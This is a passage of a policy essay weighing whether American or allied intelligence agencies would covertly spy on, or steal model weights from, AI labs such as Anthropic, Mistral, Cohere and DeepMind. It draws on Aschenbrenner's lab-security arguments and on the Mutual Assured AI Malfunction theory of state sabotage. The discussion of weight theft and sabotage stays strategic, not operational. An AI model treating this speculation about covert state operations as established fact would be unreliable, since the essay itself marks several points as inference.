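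Public silence is also weak evidence because covert operations can stay hidden for years. Suppose somebody thought before the dispute that there was a 20 percent chance that an agency had a covert way into Anthropic, and that such an operation had only a 5 percent chance of becoming public within the year. A year of silence should lower the 20 percent estimate only to about 19. The numbers are invented, but 5 percent isn't absurdly low, given how long the Belgacom and Crypto AG operations stayed hidden. The lab might not know about the operation, and if it did, it might prefer to settle the matter quietly with the government.

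Silence and gaps in the public story aren't evidence of spying either. Semafor couldn't establish how the White House had learned about the suspected Chinese access. Officials could have learned about it by watching the Chinese group, which is the NSA's ordinary job, or from a company. Covert monitoring of Anthropic would also explain it, but is the least likely of the three.

### An American agency and an allied developer

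The NSA would gain little by stealing models from Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, because the most capable models are American and Mistral already publishes the weights of many of its own. The agency would more likely want to read what the two companies' customers write and to learn about the companies' plans and contracts, as in the earlier cases involving European companies.

The June shutdown may have made these companies better targets. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder, told Bloomberg it was "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that Washington wouldn't use its leverage. He sells an alternative and so gains from the alarm, but foreign ministries and armies could easily reach the same conclusion. If they move their work from American chatbots to Mistral or Cohere, conversations that the NSA could once get by legal order will be held by companies that are harder for it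 to compel. The American government would then have given the NSA a stronger motive to break in.

Exposure of an American operation would do Washington more harm in Canada than in France. The Five Eyes custom against spying on one another covers Canada but not France, and France kept cooperating with Washington after protesting earlier American spying. Washington can also openly pressure France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, since both depend on American chips and Nvidia is one of Cohere's investors. No public evidence shows the NSA targeting either company.

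### An allied agency and an American lab

An allied agency has the strongest reason to want a copy of a model, because the best models are American and the US government decides who gets them. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the June order caught allied governments off guard, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. (The headline repeats a senator's account of a conversation with the NSA's director. A US official later said the senator had misunderstood a test of internal networks.) In September the White House asked labs to keep new models from Britain's testers until US government testers had finished.

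The allies also have a defensive motive. Soon after the June order, the Five Eyes agencies jointly warned that frontier AI could sharply change the threat from hackers within months. If GCHQ believes that, it needs to know what the newest American model could do to British networks. If Washington won't let British testers see the model, GCHQ's remaining lawful option is to ask the NSA.

Asking the NSA is a good option, though, and GCHQ would put it at risk by breaking into an American lab. GCHQ gets American intelligence, tools and data every day and could lose some of that, so the real *L* would probably be far above the 300 in the table. A delay of a few weeks couldn't justify the break-in, since a lawful copy might arrive before the operation produced anything.

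The calculation would change if Britain expected the exclusion to last for years. An official might then conclude that the alliance had already lost much of its value, which would lower *L* and raise *V*. Nothing so far suggests that this has happened. Anthropic said in June that it was working with the government to widen Mythos 5 access to more domestic and international partners.

### An allied agency and a lab at home

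Google DeepMind in London is the main case, since Canada's own agency may not direct its foreign intelligence work at Cohere. The British government has no obvious reason to act covertly against DeepMind, because it wants AI companies to stay and grow, and a scandal would give them a reason to leave. The most plausible covert work is a search for foreign spies, which the company would normally welcome.

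DeepMind's American ownership complicates the British case. If Washington put a Google model under an order like the June one, DeepMind's British staff could lose access to a model they helped build, and the company couldn't lawfully show it to the British government. GCHQ would then have a legal way to break in under British law, but it couldn't lawfully get the model by asking. Washington could hardly blame Google for a break-in the company didn't know about, so secrecy might suit both GCHQ and Google. This is hypothetical, and Britain would have to want the model badly enough to risk as much American anger as it would by hacking a lab in California.

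### The case that agencies will protect their own labs

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the labs' secrets will soon be the United States' most important national defence secrets. He thinks the main danger is China, and that a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, would give America time to make very powerful systems safe instead of racing recklessly. He wants the government to vet lab staff and the NSA to test the labs' defences constantly, because no private company knows enough about how states attack.

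On this view, an American agency that broke into an American lab would damage its own side. Every extra copy of the weights is another copy for China to steal, and the NSA lost control of its own hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers. A secret way in is also a risk, as the Juniper case suggests, and it is the kind of hole the agency is supposed to help the labs close.

These are good arguments against stealing weights or weakening a lab's systems, but they are weaker against quietly reading a few executives' messages, which creates no new copy of the model and may leave no lasting vulnerability.

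If a model matters as much as a bomber's blueprints, a government might not accept a private company's right to restrict how it uses the model. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. One security expert he consulted thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance of a successful theft by a determined China below 10 percent.

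A government takeover would mostly remove the need for spying, because officials could order the lab to give them access. But a government that expected resistance might use covert means just before announcing a takeover, to learn where every copy of the weights was and who could move or delete them. This is an inference, and no public evidence suggests that anyone is planning it.

The Anthropic dispute makes open pressure look more likely than either theft or seizure. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling authorised this and future administrations "to punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Their warning has merit because the ruling makes open punishment easier, but that also gives an agency less reason to steal from a lab.

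### What could push an agency towards covert means

An agency might want its own copy of a model for secrecy, because a lab that runs the model on its own servers could see what the agency asks, perhaps including the names of targets. But the agency doesn't have to steal a copy to get that privacy. The government's version of Claude probably gives officials some of it already. In the appeals case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate that version once it was in use, which suggests that version ran where the company had little control. Secrecy would require theft only if the agency wanted to hide from the lab that it was using the model at all.

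An agency can tolerate one lab's refusal while others sell something similar. If all the leading labs adopted Anthropic's two limits, an agency determined to cross them would have no supplier left. It could still try the courts, Congress and the Defense Production Act first, and a stolen model would be useful only for work small enough to hide. Large-scale surveillance of Americans would involve many people, and one of them might well go to a newspaper, as Snowden did.

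Writers on AI strategy do expect sabotage between rival governments. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory modelled on nuclear deterrence. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state would have to spy on the others' projects to know when to act.

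Their theory is mainly about the United States, China and Russia, and it fits allies badly because Britain, for example, doesn't expect an American lab to help conquer it. An ally might still fear that an American company was about to release something dangerous, or something that would leave the ally permanently dependent. The rational first step would be to spy on the lab, because the ally might find that its fears were wrong. Sabotage would be much harder to justify, because it would gain the ally a few months at best and the lab's engineers would be looking for whoever did it.
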